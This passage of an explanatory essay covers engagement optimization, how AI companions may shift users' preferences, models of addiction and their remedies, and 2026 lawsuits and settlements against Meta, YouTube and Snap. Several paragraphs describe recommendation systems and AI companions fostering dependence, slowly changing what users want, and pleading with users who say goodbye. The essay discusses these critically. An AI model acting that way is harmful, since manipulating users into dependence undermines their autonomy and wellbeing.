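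Optimizing over a longer period doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, which is partly why YouTube explored training its system over longer periods. But doing so can also reward changing users' preferences slowly. Suppose a companion could make a user more dependent through conversations that reduce use by 30 minutes in total this week but add 2 minutes a day from next week onward. A system that maximized use over one week would avoid those conversations, while one that maximized it over two months would choose them. OpenAI's emphasis on whether people return over weeks and months could therefore discourage short-term tricks and still favor slow changes in what users want.

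The last row of the table describes a standard that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. It requires that

value of the AI's behavior, as judged by θ ≥ value of the AI doing nothing, as judged by θ

for every state of mind θ that the user could reach. Suppose that in January Nadia would have valued six months with a companion at −20, because she had moved to the city hoping to make friends. By June she values them at +80. The company could truthfully report a satisfied customer, but the companion would fail the test. A translation app would probably pass, since Nadia would approve of it in either month.

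The test is strict enough to reject some changes that most people would welcome. If an AI coach persuaded someone who despised exercise to take it up and love it, their earlier self might still object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence seem desirable. So we also need to know how the change happened. A user who changed their mind after getting accurate information they could check has a better claim to the new preference than one who changed it because an AI companion kept pleading.

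The trials by Kirk's and Fang's teams suggest that chatbots can make people at least slightly keener to turn to an AI for companionship or personal advice. Neither trial shows that the new preferences are worse than the old ones, but a company shouldn't treat the new ones as independent evidence that its product is good for people. It could at least record what users hope to get from a companion before they start, and compare their later preferences with those answers.

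### Remedies under each model

If users are rational addicts, the main remedies are information and prices. Information about a product's risks helps people who would otherwise start using it by mistake, and a tax can make users take account of harm to others. A tax on a well-informed user who does not harm others only makes that user worse off. Where people are stuck with a product because everyone else uses it, they need to act together. Allcott and colleagues describe "Wait Until 8th", a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

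Self-control problems are a reason to help people set their own limits. Allcott and colleagues note that a limit nobody can loosen may lock people into a choice they regret, so that they abandon the tool, while a limit that is too easy to loosen does little. Apps such as One Sec try to avoid both problems by adding a short pause before another app opens. Apple's and Google's built-in limits mostly let people override them immediately. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to prompt people to set limits, or to start everyone with a default limit that they can change or turn off. A default would be a small inconvenience to satisfied users and would reach people who would never look for one in a settings menu. It would do less for adolescents who don't want a limit.

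Incentive sensitization gives more support to restricting cues and design, because facts and resolutions may not stop an urge once a cue has triggered it. A regulator might require companies to turn notifications off by default, or forbid AI companions to plead with users who say goodbye. There is little evidence that feeds or chatbots sensitize anyone, so the model would be a weak basis for sweeping bans. But milder rules don't depend on it, because turning notifications off by default would also help people with ordinary habits or present bias, and a rational user who wanted notifications could turn them back on in a few seconds.

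Bans on particular features are riskier, because a feature's effects can vary with the content. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that automatically refilling a bowl of salad is fine even if refilling a bowl of chips is not. Autoplay may waste the time of someone watching one-minute clips but help someone following a course of lectures.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and later settlements

American courts have started to treat design as a possible cause of harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., a woman of 20 who traced her addiction to social media back to her childhood. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because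 federal law shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

The verdict is not evidence for either theory of addiction. The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent and caused harm, not whether K.G.M.'s "wanting" had outgrown her "liking" or whether she would have endorsed her use. Because she started as a child, even someone who accepts rational addiction could agree with the jury.

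The verdict may not stand. The judge refused to order a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Several later cases ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Meta settled with another teenager in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap then settled during jury selection in the second Los Angeles test trial, which ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

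A settlement in August may affect more users than the verdict. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to restrict teenagers' access and notifications at night, prompt them to pause, and let them switch to a feed that isn't personalized. According to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), teenagers would have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent could lift, though the settlement needed a court's approval.

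These measures combine the remedies. The night-time rules reduce cues, and the daily limit works like a commitment device that someone else has chosen. The choice of feed could matter if teenagers use it, since people in the Douyin experiment who turned off personalized recommendations used the app less afterwards. But infinite scroll remains, and a time limit cuts off conversations with close friends as well as scrolling that teenagers regret.

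The settlement also addresses competition. About $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If they do, Meta must also tighten its time limits. This resembles the agreement in Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which companies stop competing for the same minutes, but here a court could enforce each company's part.

Rules for AI companions are less developed. A judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month and to restrict its AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on informing users. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, they must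 also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which attract rats more strongly than reliable ones do, but legislators removed that provision. The reminders may help a teenager who talks all afternoon, but one who talks for an hour every night would never see them.
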